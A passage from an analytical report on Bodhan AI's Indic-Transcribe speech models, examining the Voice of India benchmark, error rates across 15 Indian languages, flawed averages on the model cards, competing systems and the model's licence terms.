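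The benchmark's clips average 6.3 seconds and last at most 30 seconds, which is also Indic-Transcribe's limit. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how the model performs on longer recordings that users have to split up.

The team selected the final clips so that each cluster's share of them matched its share of the population in the 2011 census. Among otherwise suitable clips, it favoured those with rare words. A word that occurred no more than 100 times in the collection had a weight of 50, and one that occurred more than 1,000 times had 0.5. A clip's score was the average weight of its words. A clip of ten common words scores 0.5, and replacing one of them with a rare word raises the score to (50 + 9 × 0.5) / 10 = 5.45. The test therefore contains more unusual vocabulary than ordinary conversation, which probably makes it harder.

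The number of people recorded varies widely by language. The Telugu audio comes from 7,833 people, who average 24 seconds each, while the Kannada audio comes from 320 people, who average nearly five minutes each. A few unusual voices can therefore affect the Kannada score much more than the Telugu score.

### Checking the transcripts

Speech recognition models produced a first draft of each transcript, which a native speaker checked against the audio. Bhogale and colleagues report six further rounds of checks by independent annotators, who sent doubtful clips back to be transcribed again. Josh Talks instead describes a six-stage pipeline in which people check the transcript in only three stages. The other stages are the machine draft and two for building and approving the lattice.

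The source of the drafts could affect the results, because checkers may keep a model's wording where it is acceptable. The team used its own versions of Whisper to produce the drafts for 11 languages, and AI4Bharat's Indic Conformer for Assamese, Odia, Urdu and Maithili. In the April results, Indic Conformer came first in Maithili and second in the other three, but no higher than fourth in any of the 11 languages drafted with Whisper.

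One would expect that pattern if the drafts gave Indic Conformer an advantage. But the team may have chosen it for those four languages because it was already good at them, and some strong competitors don't support all four. If Bodhan AI used Indic Conformer to label training audio, Indic-Transcribe could have inherited some of the same wording, but the developers haven't disclosed how they made their automatic transcripts.

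### What the benchmark found

None of the 14 systems in the April paper had an error rate below 20% in all 15 languages. Sarvam Audio had the lowest or joint lowest rate in 12, but it got more than a fifth of the words wrong in Bhojpuri and Maithili. Short clips were harder because they offer less context. Amazon's system had an error rate of 18.7% on clips under two seconds and 10.5% on those over five. Error rates were about three to four percentage points lower for women's speech than for men's.

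The mix of languages in a district can greatly affect its average error rate, as in Gorakhpur, in eastern Uttar Pradesh. Josh Talks reports an error rate of 38.5% there across four systems and attributes it to the Bhojpuri spoken in the district. In the later report on ElevenLabs, Scribe v2 had an error rate of only 5.8% on Hindi speakers from Gorakhpur, though the two reports cover different systems and dates.

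Error rates also vary within a single language. In Josh Talks' report, Scribe v2's Hindi error rate ranged from 2.4% to 12.1% across 238 districts, with the highest rates concentrated in Haryanvi-speaking areas. Some of the spread may be chance, since a district needed only 20 clips to be included. The 9.4% rate for Sonipat, in Haryana, is somewhat more reliable because it is based on 133 clips.

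### The case for a closed test

If developers can download a test, they can train on it, either deliberately or by accident when they collect data from the web. A model can then score well on the test without improving on new speech. Keeping most of Voice of India private makes such training harder.

Josh Talks compares results on Voice of India with results on FLEURS, a public set of read sentences. In Tamil, GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 18.6% on FLEURS and 64.2% on Voice of India, while Sarvam Audio had 14.2% on both. Josh Talks attributes the higher error rates on Voice of India to overfitting to public tests, but casual telephone speech is also much harder to transcribe than reading aloud, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

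A private test can still leak, because Josh Talks has to send the recordings to a commercial service to score it. The company could in principle keep the audio, though not the reference transcripts. Open-weight models such as Indic-Transcribe avoid this risk because Josh Talks can run them on its own computers.

Outsiders can't rerun the full test because it uses private data. Bodhan AI lists an error rate of 9.3% for Gemini 3 Pro in Hindi, while Josh Talks lists 4.7% in its Microsoft report. Different settings or versions of the lattice might explain the gap, but nobody can check this without that data.

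Outsiders can examine a public sample and the scoring program, and developers can ask Josh Talks to score a model on the private set. Tests can therefore be repeated, but Josh Talks controls them.

### The developers' link to the benchmark

AI4Bharat helped build both Indic-Transcribe and the benchmark. Khapra and Kaushal Bhogale, both part of Bodhan AI, co-wrote the benchmark paper and the paper that introduced the OI-WER metric. A researcher at Sarvam AI, whose service is Indic-Transcribe's closest competitor in the published results, also co-wrote the OI-WER paper.

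Josh Talks states that "no model provider sees the held-out audio or the lattice references," but doesn't explain how this applies to AI4Bharat, which is both a partner in the benchmark and a model developer. The benchmark paper and the model cards don't describe any separation between the benchmark and model teams or list who had access to the private recordings. Bodhan AI doesn't report checking its training data for overlap with the test.

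There is no published evidence that test recordings entered the training data. The language filter left about 1,000 hours per language, of which the benchmark uses at most 53. Training on the rest could still give a model an advantage, because those recordings share the test's platform, topics and perhaps speakers. No source reports that Bodhan AI did this, but it can't be ruled out because the company hasn't disclosed its training sources.

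It is also unclear who ran the test. The Microsoft report, dated August 2026, lists the same 15 scores for Core that Bodhan AI published in September. Josh Talks may have tested the model before its release or copied the developers' figures. Another speech leaderboard separates these roles more clearly, with Appen supplying private recordings and only Hugging Face running the evaluations (Appen, 2026).

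Vimarsha allows a partial check, because its 100 hours of audio and its lattices are public, so anyone can run Indic-Transcribe on them. But it isn't independent of AI4Bharat either. Its field recordings follow the same procedure as AI4Bharat's IndicVoices dataset, and AI4Bharat's Indic Conformer has the lowest average error rate on Vimarsha, ahead of the Sarvam systems that beat it on Voice of India.

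## Results and comparison with other systems

Core has the lowest error rates in the comparison that Bodhan AI published for Voice of India, the closed test of Indian telephone speech. Its average is 8.7%, or one error every 11 or 12 words. Saaras V3, Sarvam AI's commercial service, comes second and Flex third. Five of the nine systems compared are shown below. The figures are percentages measured with OI-WER, the metric that accepts listed spelling variants.

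| Language | Core | Saaras V3 | Flex | Indic Conformer | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Bengali | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| Urdu | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 8.0 | 10.6 |
| Marathi | 5.7 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 14.0 |
| Kannada | 7.4 | 8.8 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| Assamese | 8.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 | 13.1 | 23.7 |
| Punjabi | 8.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 19.3 |
| Odia | 8.7 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 13.1 | 25.7 |
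| Tamil | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Gujarati | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 18.1 |
| Maithili | 11.3 | 14.2 | 15.1 | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Telugu | 11.4 | 13.5 | 13.1 | 20.0 | 24.6 |
| Malayalam | 11.5 | 12.2 | 13.7 | 28.2 | 21.0 |
| Bhojpuri | 13.3 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 30.3 | 24.1 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 13.6 | 14.0 | 13.6 | 24.5 | 19.6 |
| Average as published | 8.7 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 17.8 | 21.1 |

Core beats Saaras V3 in all 15 languages, but five of them (Bhojpuri, Maithili, Urdu, Odia and Telugu) account for 70% of its total advantage. The gap is 0.3 points in both Hindi and Punjabi, and 0.1 in Tamil. The Tamil result is best read as a tie, because the gap before rounding could be anything from almost zero to 0.2 and Bodhan AI gives no margins of error.

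Flex beats Saaras V3 in Bengali, Chhattisgarhi, Odia, Telugu and Urdu, but by more than a point only in Urdu. Saaras also offers mixed-script and romanized output, so accuracy is not a strong reason for a developer who wants those formats to choose Flex. Flex's clearer advantages are that anyone can download it and that it covers four Indian languages outside the official 22.

Core leads Saaras V3 by an average of 2.2 points in Assamese, Maithili, Odia and Urdu, compared with 1.1 points in the other languages. AI4Bharat's Indic Conformer generated the first drafts of the reference transcripts for only these four languages, which may have given Core a slight advantage. But Saaras V3 may also be weaker in these languages, and Core's largest lead is in Bhojpuri, where the drafts came from a version of Whisper. Without the four languages, Core still leads, with an error rate of 8.8% against 9.9%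 for Saaras V3.

Core makes 31% to 38% fewer errors than Indic Conformer in those four languages and 43% to 59% fewer in the other 11. Either the drafts helped Indic Conformer in the four languages or it was already better at them.

Bhogale and colleagues describe a 20% error rate as a common limit for practical use. In April, none of the 14 systems they tested stayed below it in every language. Core, Flex and Saaras V3 now do, although some of the apparent progress since April probably comes from changes to the test. The average error rate fell from 19.0% to 16.6% for Indic Conformer and from 35.7% to 33.0% for OmniASR LLM 7B, an open model from Meta, even though both have downloadable weights, which normally stay the same. Accepting more spellings would lower their error rates, but Indic Conformer also got worse in Malayalam and Punjabi, so something else must have changed too.

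### The averages on the model cards

The published averages make Core's lead look larger than it is. Adding up each system's 15 scores and dividing by 15 reproduces Core's average but none of the others:

| System | Published average | Mean of all 15 languages | Mean of seven languages, Maithili to Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 8.7 | 8.7 | 9.4 |
| Saaras V3 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 10.7 |
| Flex | 11.3 | 10.4 | 11.3 |
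| Indic Conformer | 17.8 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.1 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.1 | 19.8 | 23.1 |
| Gemma E4B | 36.1 | 30.0 | 36.1 |
| OmniASR LLM 7B | 44.5 | 33.0 | 44.5 |
| OmniASR CTC 7B | 62.5 | 54.0 | 62.5 |

The mismatch almost certainly arises because the published averages cover only seven of the 15 languages. Maithili, Malayalam, Marathi, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu sit next to each other on the cards, and their mean (last column) matches the published average for seven of the eight systems other than Core. Gemini 3 Pro is off by 0.1, which rounding in the individual scores can explain. A spreadsheet formula that covered seven columns instead of 15 would produce this result. Those seven leave out Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, the easiest languages for most of the systems, so the published averages are too high.

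Core's row probably doesn't have the mistake because someone added it later. What appears to be Bodhan AI's draft of the Flex card, on the spark-ux account, already has the same eight averages but no row for Core.

The published averages for Saaras V3 and Flex are above their simple means across languages, and a different weighting can't explain the difference. For its own overall ranking, Josh Talks pools the errors from all languages and divides by the total number of reference words, so languages with more words count for more. Weighting by hours of audio, a rough substitute for word counts, gives about 8.3% for Core, 9.5% for Saaras V3 and 9.9% for Flex, all below the simple means.

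When all 15 languages are counted for both systems, Core leads Saaras V3 by 1.4 points instead of 2.0, which means 14% fewer errors instead of 19%. Flex trails Saaras by 0.3 points, half the published gap. The order of the nine systems stays the same.

According to Sankrityayan, a chart in the developers' release post gives a third average for Flex, 11.1%. This differs from both 10.4% and 11.3%, and the chart may come from a different test run.

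Core's scores improved slightly before release. Bodhan AI's draft Core card gives an average of 8.53% for 14 languages, excluding Chhattisgarhi, and the published scores for the same languages average 8.3%. No language got worse, and Maithili and Malayalam improved by about half a point each. The other systems' scores are identical in the draft and published Flex cards. Bodhan AI may have finished training a better version of Core, or may have rescored Core with newer spelling lists without rescoring the other systems. The draft also counts 283,668 clips, about 11,000 fewer than the full benchmark has in those languages.

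The Chhattisgarhi score is a smaller problem. Core doesn't officially support the language, and it is the only one where Core and Flex have the same score. Without Chhattisgarhi, both systems keep their ranking, with Core at 8.3% and Saaras V3 at 9.8%.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the missing competitors

Gemini 3 Pro does much better in other Voice of India results than on Bodhan AI's cards. Josh Talks' August report on ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 leaves out Maithili, which Scribe doesn't support, so these averages cover the other 14 languages:

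| System | Hindi | Bhojpuri | Chhattisgarhi | Tamil | Mean of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 3.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Saaras V3 | 3.8 | 17.9 | 14.0 | 9.1 | 9.8 |
| Flex | 4.1 | 18.5 | 13.6 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, August report | 4.7 | 15.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 12.6 |
| Scribe v2 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, April paper | 6.0 | 18.4 | 17.2 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
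| Gemini 3 Pro, Bodhan AI's cards | 9.3 | 24.1 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 18.3 |

In the August figures, Core's lead over Gemini 3 Pro falls from 9.8 points to 4.1. Gemini is slightly ahead of Core in Chhattisgarhi, and ahead of Flex in both Chhattisgarhi and Bhojpuri.

Six systems besides Core and Flex appear in both the August report and Bodhan AI's comparison. For all of them except Gemini 3 Pro, the two sets of scores agree to within 0.2 points in every language, so a general change in the audio or the scoring can't explain the difference in Gemini 3 Pro's scores. In the cards, Gemini 3 Pro also does worse than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash in Bhojpuri, Hindi, Kannada and Odia, but it does better in every language in both the April paper and the August report. Bodhan AI's figures for Gemini 3 Pro therefore probably come from an unusually poor run.

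Gemini is a general-purpose model that takes written instructions, so a different prompt could change its transcripts a lot. Google can also update a hosted model without renaming it. Bodhan AI doesn't publish the prompt, the settings or the date of the test, so nobody can tell which of these caused the difference. The August results are the fairer comparison for someone choosing between Gemini and Indic-Transcribe.

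Bodhan AI leaves Scribe v2 and Amazon Transcribe, two of the stronger commercial systems, out of its comparison. The likely reason is that neither covers all the benchmark's languages. Both lack Maithili, and Amazon Transcribe also lacks Assamese and Urdu. A heading in the draft Flex card limited the table to systems that cover every language, but the published cards dropped it, which makes the omission harder to understand.

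Core has a lower error rate than Scribe v2 in all 14 languages they share. Its lead in Urdu remains after a correction for clips that Scribe transcribed in the wrong script. Core also beats Amazon in all 12 languages they share, with an average error rate of 8.8% against Amazon's 14.0%. Flex beats Amazon in the same 12 languages and loses to Scribe only in Bhojpuri.

### What the error rate leaves out

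Two systems with the same error rate can make different kinds of mistakes. Josh Talks breaks down the errors for several commercial systems, but has published no such analysis for Indic-Transcribe. Missing words make up between 8% and 25% of Scribe v2's errors, depending on the language, compared with 12% to 49% for the other systems in the comparison. Readers may be less likely to notice a missing word than a wrong one, which can look out of place.

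Josh Talks calls a substituted word "unsupported" if it meets three conditions: it isn't among the reference's accepted words anywhere in the clip, no other system produced it for the same audio, and it sounds very different from every accepted word. On average over 13 languages, 9.9% of Scribe v2's substitutions are unsupported, compared with 6.3% of Saaras V3's. Most unsupported substitutions are ordinary words in the wrong place, which makes them hard to spot without listening to the recording.

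The gap between systems also varies with clip length. In six languages for which Josh Talks released detailed results, Scribe v2 trails Saaras V3 by 9.8 points on clips under two seconds but by only 1.3 points on clips of 14 to 16 seconds. Core reports a single average per language, so it doesn't separate the short clips that matter for an app that listens for one-word answers from the longer ones that matter for a lecture archive.

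Scribe v2 also wrote its internal control tokens into the transcript in 57 clips. Sometimes they preceded a correct sentence, but in the worst cases they replaced the sentence. Indic-Transcribe uses control tokens too, to set the language and output style. There are no reports of them leaking into its transcripts, but a developer could check, because such a rare fault would barely change an average error rate.

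### Languages and uses without a score

Twelve of Flex's 27 languages and 11 of Core's 25, including English and Santali, have no accuracy score on the model cards. Voice of India covers only 15 languages, so Bodhan AI would have needed another test for the rest. Bodhan AI advises users to check the per-language scores before choosing a low-resource language and singles out Bhili as weak, although the cards give no score for it.

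Santali has no published scores, and it is the only supported language in the Ol Chiki script, so there is no published evidence of how well the model writes that script. The three languages with more than one script, Kashmiri, Manipuri and Sindhi, have no scores either.

Bodhan AI may have unpublished results for some of these languages. Its draft Core card warns that Kashmiri, Sanskrit, Bodo and Bhili are among the languages with the highest error rates, which suggests that someone had measured them. AI4Bharat's public Vimarsha test covers all 22 scheduled languages and could supply most of the missing results, though not those for English, Bhili or Haryanvi.

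Bodhan AI says on the Flex card that it benchmarked the model's English on speakers from 19 states, but it gives no result. The test set may have been Svarah, a collection of Indian-accented English that Sarvam AI's *Introducing Saaras V3* describes as having 117 speakers from 19 states. Sarvam reports testing Saaras V3 on Svarah, so a Svarah score for Flex would allow a direct comparison. Without an English result, Flex's good results in 15 other languages are weak evidence of its accuracy in English, where the decoder has to handle different vocabulary and spelling.

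Voice of India provides indirect evidence on Haryanvi, though only for competing systems, because it includes Hindi speakers from Haryanvi-speaking districts. Josh Talks lists the best comparison system for six of these districts. It is Saaras V3 in each, with error rates from 2.3% in Gurgaon to 5.7% in Sonipat. Saaras V3's overall Hindi error rate is 3.8%, so it performs fairly well with these speakers, though many of them may have spoken standard Hindi with a local accent. Bodhan AI could publish the same breakdown for Flex, which has a separate Haryanvi label.

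The cards also lack scores for Flex's mixed-script and romanized output. Voice of India accepts English words in Latin letters, but its reference transcripts don't romanize whole Hindi or Tamil sentences. To test romanized output fairly, Bodhan AI would need new references that accept several romanizations of each word. For mixed-script output, it would need to check separately whether spoken numbers become the right digits.

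Bodhan AI also doesn't give separate results for education, agriculture and healthcare, the three fields where it advertises a deep vocabulary. Bhogale and colleagues generated conversation topics in fields including healthcare and agriculture, so they may be able to compare error rates by topic using the existing recordings. A more useful healthcare test would count mistakes in drug names and doses, because a system can get most of a conversation right and still get these critical words wrong.

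The best available evidence on Core and Flex comes from one benchmark that AI4Bharat helped create, because no outside group appears to have published a test of either on other recordings.

### Newer and broader systems

Voice of India's August results don't include the several competing speech models below. Their error rates come from other tests, so they aren't a reliable basis for ranking these models against Core.

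| System | Indian languages, excluding English | How to use it | Live transcription | Main published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core and Flex | 24 and 26 | Download or hosted service | No | Voice of India |
| Saaras V4 | 22 | Hosted service | Yes | Sarvam AI's tests on public data |
| Muse Voice Transcribe | 5 | Hosted service | Yes | Artificial Analysis ranking cited by Meta |
| SraVaani 1.0 | 65 | Download | In a separate model | Its developers' tests on eight benchmarks |

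#### Saaras V4

Saaras V3 is no longer Sarvam's newest model. Sarvam AI (2026) added Saaras V4 to its service in July, two months before Bodhan AI published its comparison. At that point V3 was still the default and recommended version, so Bodhan AI had a reason to test it. Sample code in Sarvam AI's documentation now uses V4. Core's narrow lead over V3 in languages such as Tamil and Hindi may not hold against V4.

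Sarvam has improved its models quickly. V2.5, from June 2025, covered 11 languages and had a word error rate of about 22% on IndicVoices, AI4Bharat's collection of field recordings. V3 covered all 22 scheduled languages.

According to Business Standard's *Sarvam AI Saaras V4* (2026), V4 joins an audio encoder to a 3-billion-parameter language model that Sarvam trained from scratch. The language model alone is more than twice the size of Indic-Transcribe. It is a hybrid state-space model. A state-space layer keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has processed and updates that summary at each step:

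*hₜ* = *A hₜ₋₁* + *B xₜ*

Here *xₜ* is the new input, *hₜ* is the summary, and the matrices *A* and *B* control how much old and new information the layer keeps. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the recording is, whereas self-attention has to process more earlier material as the recording goes on. A "hybrid" model usually combines such layers with some attention layers, which are better at retrieving exact details from earlier in the recording.

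Saaras V4 can transcribe live speech, and Sarvam says the model produces the first token in under 150 milliseconds. It has five output modes: word-for-word, native script with digits (which Flex lacks), mixed-script, romanized and translated into English. Developers can also supply key terms they expect to hear, such as names.

Sarvam claims the best results in all 22 Indian languages, based on its own assessment. It tested ten of them on Vistaar, a public collection of test sets, using ordinary word error rate and LLM-WER. In LLM-WER, a language model judges whether a difference between two transcripts changes the meaning. The metric could therefore ignore a harmless spelling difference but still penalize a missing "not", which OI-WER counts like any other error. However, LLM-WER scores can change if the language model changes.

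V4 identifies languages much more accurately than Flex in the reported figures. Sarvam reports a 5.22% error rate for V4 across the 22 languages, using verified IndicVoices recordings. In Bodhan AI's figures, Flex identifies Hindi, Maithili and Urdu correctly less than half the time. The recordings may differ, and V4 has fewer labels to choose from because it doesn't list Bhojpuri or Haryanvi. V4 still seems the better choice when an app doesn't know the speaker's language.

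#### Systems for live speech

Voice of India's August results include two systems made for live transcription, and both did much worse than Core. Error rates ranged from 8.0% to 33.6% across nine languages for Microsoft's system and from 10.4% to 39.6% across 11 for OpenAI's. Core's ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%, but it receives the whole clip before transcribing, so the gap reflects both the quality of the models and the difficulty of live transcription.

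Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe handles that difficulty differently. According to IANS's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026), the model receives sound in 80-millisecond pieces, the same length that each of Indic-Transcribe's encoder vectors represents. After each piece, it either writes a token or waits for more sound, so it can write an obvious word at once and wait longer for an ambiguous one.

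Meta trained this behaviour with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. It multiplied a reward for accuracy by a reward for speed, possibly so that the model couldn't make up for bad transcripts by being fast. Suppose a very fast but careless transcript earns 0.1 for accuracy and 1.0 for speed, and a balanced one earns 0.5 for each. Adding the rewards would favour the careless transcript, 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them favours the balanced one, 0.25 to 0.1.

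Muse can also separate more than 20 speakers in recordings over an hour long. Indic-Transcribe needs other software to do this. Meta says Muse ranked first on 1 September 2026 on the live transcription leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The ranking doesn't include error rates for Hindi or any other Indian language. Muse supports only five Indian languages, so it can't replace Indic-Transcribe in most of the languages that Core covers.

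Chariot, an Indian company founded by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, makes a stronger claim for its newer system, Chariot-1-ASR Realtime. In an October announcement carried by Odisha Diary, *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google* (2026), the company says this live model is more accurate than every rival it tested in the ten most spoken Indian languages, including systems that process the full recording first. That would be impressive, given how far the live systems trail in Voice of India's August results. But the ranking is Chariot's own, and a score on Voice of India would make the claim much easier to judge.

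#### SraVaani 1.0

SraVaani 1.0, from the Indian Institute of Science and its ARTPARK centre, covers more than twice as many languages as Flex. It uses the same FastConformer encoder design as Indic-Transcribe, but its developers trained it from scratch in three stages on far less data. *SraVaani 1.0* lists the hours of each type of audio.

The developers began with 31,255 hours of speech without transcripts from Vaani, a large collection of recordings from across India. They used contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell a matching example from wrong ones. In the usual version for speech, the software hides part of a recording and the model has to pick the hidden sound from several candidates. If *c* is the model's vector for the gap, *q* the correct sound and *τ* a number that controls how sharply the model must separate the candidates, the training error is

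−log [ exp(sim(*c*, *q*) / *τ*) / Σₖ exp(sim(*c*, *qₖ*) / *τ*) ]

The function "sim" measures how similar two vectors are, and the sum covers the correct sound and the wrong candidates. Suppose there are three candidates and, after division by *τ*, the correct one has a similarity of 2 and the others have 1 and 0. The model then gives the correct sound a probability of about 67%. As training raises this probability, the encoder learns which sounds tend to occur together. This helps most in languages with many recordings but few transcripts.

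Vaani pairs its recordings with images, and in the next stage the developers trained the encoder to match the two. If speakers of two languages describe the same picture of a well, their recordings should end up with related vectors even though the words sound different. The encoder can therefore learn something about meaning without a transcript or translation. The developers report that this stage particularly helped low-resource languages.

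In the final stage of training, SraVaani learned to transcribe from 31,263 hours of speech with transcripts, taken from 24 public datasets. That is about one-fortieth of the 1.3 million hours used to train Indic-Transcribe, though the larger total includes synthetic speech and automatic transcripts. Other researchers can examine SraVaani's datasets, but Bodhan AI hasn't identified its sources.

SraVaani can produce text in two ways. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) labels each encoder vector with a piece of text or a blank, then merges repeats and removes the blanks. For example, "p p – aa aa n – ch" becomes "paanch". The token-and-duration transducer (TDT) predicts a piece of text and how many vectors to skip before the next prediction, so it spends little time on silences and long vowels. Both methods follow the audio in order and usually produce text faster than a decoder like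 Indic-Transcribe's.

The developers compared SraVaani with three other multilingual systems on eight benchmarks. It had the lowest word error rate for many combinations of language and dataset and was competitive in languages with plenty of training data. It was the only open model in the comparison that could transcribe several tribal languages, so the results for those languages measure its accuracy but don't show that it outperformed another system.

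Those tribal-language tests use only recordings from Vaani, which also supplied the audio for SraVaani's first two stages. Even if the test clips weren't used in training, their topics and recording conditions will be similar to those of the training audio. SraVaani may do less well on telephone calls, just as Core may do less well outside Voice of India. To compare the two models in a language that both cover but Voice of India doesn't, someone would need to transcribe a few hours of their own recordings with each.

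## Licence, cost and use

Anyone can try Core and Flex on their own recordings by downloading the weights or sending audio to Bodhan AI's hosted service. The download is free, but users must log in to Hugging Face, share contact details and agree to the Indic Open Model License v1.0, which restricts some uses that ordinary open-source licences allow.

### What the licence permits

Bodhan AI summarises the licence in plain language on both model cards. The full text, which also covers matters such as termination and disputes, takes precedence where the two differ. According to the summary, anyone may run the model, change it, build it into their own product and share copies, without payment. Permitted changes include fine-tuning, quantization (storing the parameters less precisely to save memory) and distillation (training a second model on the first one's output).

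Five conditions apply:

1. **Credit.** Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must name Bodhan AI and AI4Bharat as its source and keep the existing notices.
2. **Same licence.** A modified version must carry the same licence when its maker gives it to others or runs it as a service for them.
3. **Permission to host.** Running the model as a service that other people or companies call directly requires Bodhan AI's written approval. Nonprofit, government and academic users are exempt, as is anyone who publicly releases an equally capable open version within 90 days.
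4. **Banned uses.** The list covers sexual content involving minors, weapons development, mass surveillance and social scoring, disinformation, unsupervised automated decisions about people's legal rights, deepfakes without consent, robocalls and phone scams, and romantic AI companions. Nobody is exempt.
5. **Very large products.** A product with at least 500 million monthly users or $250 million in annual revenue needs a separate commercial licence. Nonprofit, government and academic users are exempt here too.

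Some of the bans, such as the one on voice clones, fit Bodhan AI's text-to-speech model better than a transcription model. The ban on mass surveillance is the most relevant to Indic-Transcribe, since cheap transcription makes it practical to search millions of phone calls. The ban on automated decisions would cover a welfare office that let software reject claims based only on transcribed calls.

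Five hundred million users is about a third of India's population, so most growing companies would reach the revenue limit first. It is less clear whose revenue counts. The summary refers to the product's revenue, so a large bank that used Core only in its own call centre might stay below the limit. Another model's licence, listed in the licence-text database ScanCode LicenseDB, explicitly counts the annual revenue of the user and its affiliates. Its limits are also lower, at 100 million monthly users or 1 billion yuan (roughly $140 million).

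Users must also follow the licence of the NVIDIA base model, Canary-1b-v2. This licence is CC BY 4.0, according to phequals, a developer who converted Flex for Apple computers. CC BY 4.0 allows commercial use and mainly requires credit, so the stricter conditions come from Bodhan AI. A company that can't accept them could start from Canary instead, but would have to do all the training on Indian languages itself.

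### A school, a startup and a transcription company

A school can run Core on its own computer and transcribe as many lessons as it likes without asking permission. It can also give a copy to another school, along with the credit and the licence.

The school's main difficulty would be equipment. In three runs on a Mac, phequals' conversion took about six seconds to transcribe a 30-second sample. Muesli, a Mac app that uses the conversion, cuts long recordings into 28-second chunks that overlap by one second. A 45-minute lesson would produce 100 chunks and take about ten minutes to transcribe at that speed. An older classroom PC could be much slower.

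A startup could build an app that turns farmers' spoken notes into text. It needs no permission if it runs the model on its own servers and uses it only to power the app. If the app stores the model on each phone, the startup is distributing the model and has to include the credit and the licence text. sookie90, who converted Flex for an app called Veere, reads the full licence as allowing such distribution in commercial products. Under that reading, a converted or compressed model is also a modified version and must keep the same licence.

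If the startup fine-tunes Flex on farming vocabulary and ships the result inside its app, a competitor who extracts the weights may reuse them under the same terms. The startup can avoid this in practice by keeping the model on a server, because the licence summary doesn't require it to hand over the weights. Nothing in the summary extends the licence to the rest of the app's code.

Suppose a company fine-tunes Core on medical dictation and charges hospitals by the minute to transcribe audio that their software sends through an API. The company must either get Bodhan AI's written approval or publish an equally capable version within 90 days. The summary doesn't explain when the 90 days begin, who decides whether two versions are equally capable, or what a company that hosts Core unchanged would have to release.

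The distinction between the startup and the API company can also be unclear. A meeting app that offers transcription among many other features is probably the developer's own product. A website where customers upload audio and get a transcript does little more than run the model for them, so its owner would be wise to ask first.

### Whether the model is "open"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source licences, defines open source by ten criteria. The two most relevant here are criterion 5, which rules out discrimination against persons or groups, and criterion 6, which rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour. Sado (2026) refers to both in *Submission*, a message to the OSI's licence-review mailing list about a different licence.

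The Indic licence conflicts with both because it sets different terms for commercial hosts and very large companies, and bans particular uses. The definition makes no exception for bans that most people would support. The licence's credit and same-licence conditions are compatible with the definition, since the GNU General Public License, a well-known open-source licence, has similar ones.

The OSI also defines open-source AI as AI that people are free to use, study, modify and share. Developers must publish the parameters, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Bodhan AI provides the parameters and the code for running the model but hasn't identified its training sources, so Indic-Transcribe wouldn't meet the definition even under a more permissive licence. Business Standard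 accurately calls it "open-weight" in its headline.

Launch reports in The Week and DT Next (*Bodhan AI launches 4 open models for multilingual education*) describe the models as "Digital Public Goods". The term also has a formal meaning. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed international initiative, checks products against its Digital Public Goods Standard and keeps a registry of those that pass. The standard has nine requirements, including an approved open licence, good documentation and compliance with privacy law. For software, the alliance accepts only OSI-approved licences, so the hosting rule and the banned uses would be serious obstacles to registration.

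The phrase "digital public good" fits Indic-Transcribe better in its everyday sense, as a publicly backed resource that schools and governments can use for free. A government buyer that needs a certified digital public good should rely on the registry rather than launch publicity.

The terms are also stricter than those of some earlier models from AI4Bharat. AIKosh's *Indic-Conformer model for ASR* lists a 115-million-parameter speech model for North Indian languages under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice is kept. AIKosh lists the translation model IndicTrans2 under the same licence. AI4Bharat also released its training data and scripts, so it comes much closer to meeting the OSI's definition of open-source AI.

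### The case for and against the restrictions

One argument for the restrictions is that a company could otherwise take a publicly backed model, improve it privately and sell access without giving anything back. People who build Indian language datasets have the same worry. SFLC.in's *Draft of Open Data License for Consultation* proposes terms that would require anyone who uses a community's dataset to contribute back and would bar them from making it proprietary. The draft responds partly to the work of Swecha, a group that builds Telugu speech datasets, and to the risk that large organisations will take such data without credit.

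A same-licence rule alone wouldn't prevent this, because a company that keeps its improved model on a server never has to give anyone a copy. The hosting rule covers this case by making the company either publish an equally good version or negotiate. The OSI-approved GNU Affero General Public License handles the same problem in software by requiring anyone who runs a modified program over a network to offer users its source code. Bodhan AI could similarly have required hosts to publish their changes, without keeping the right to refuse permission.

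The other main argument is preventing harm. SIL International's licence for models of indigenous languages aims to protect indigenous communities from harmful uses, and it also restricts commercial use. Bodhan AI's terms are milder, since they allow businesses to use the model. The gated download may help a little with enforcement, because Bodhan AI has contact details for the people who accepted the terms. But someone planning phone scams can give a false name or get a copy from somebody else. The bans are more likely to influence established companies, which employ lawyers and have reputations to protect.

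*The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025) argues that most licences written for particular models are too complex, too restrictive or legally ambiguous. The "equally capable" exception is an example of this ambiguity. The Linux Foundation has drafted a permissive alternative, OpenMDW, which covers a model's parameters and related materials in one licence. Startups could adopt models under a standard licence like this without studying new terms each time.

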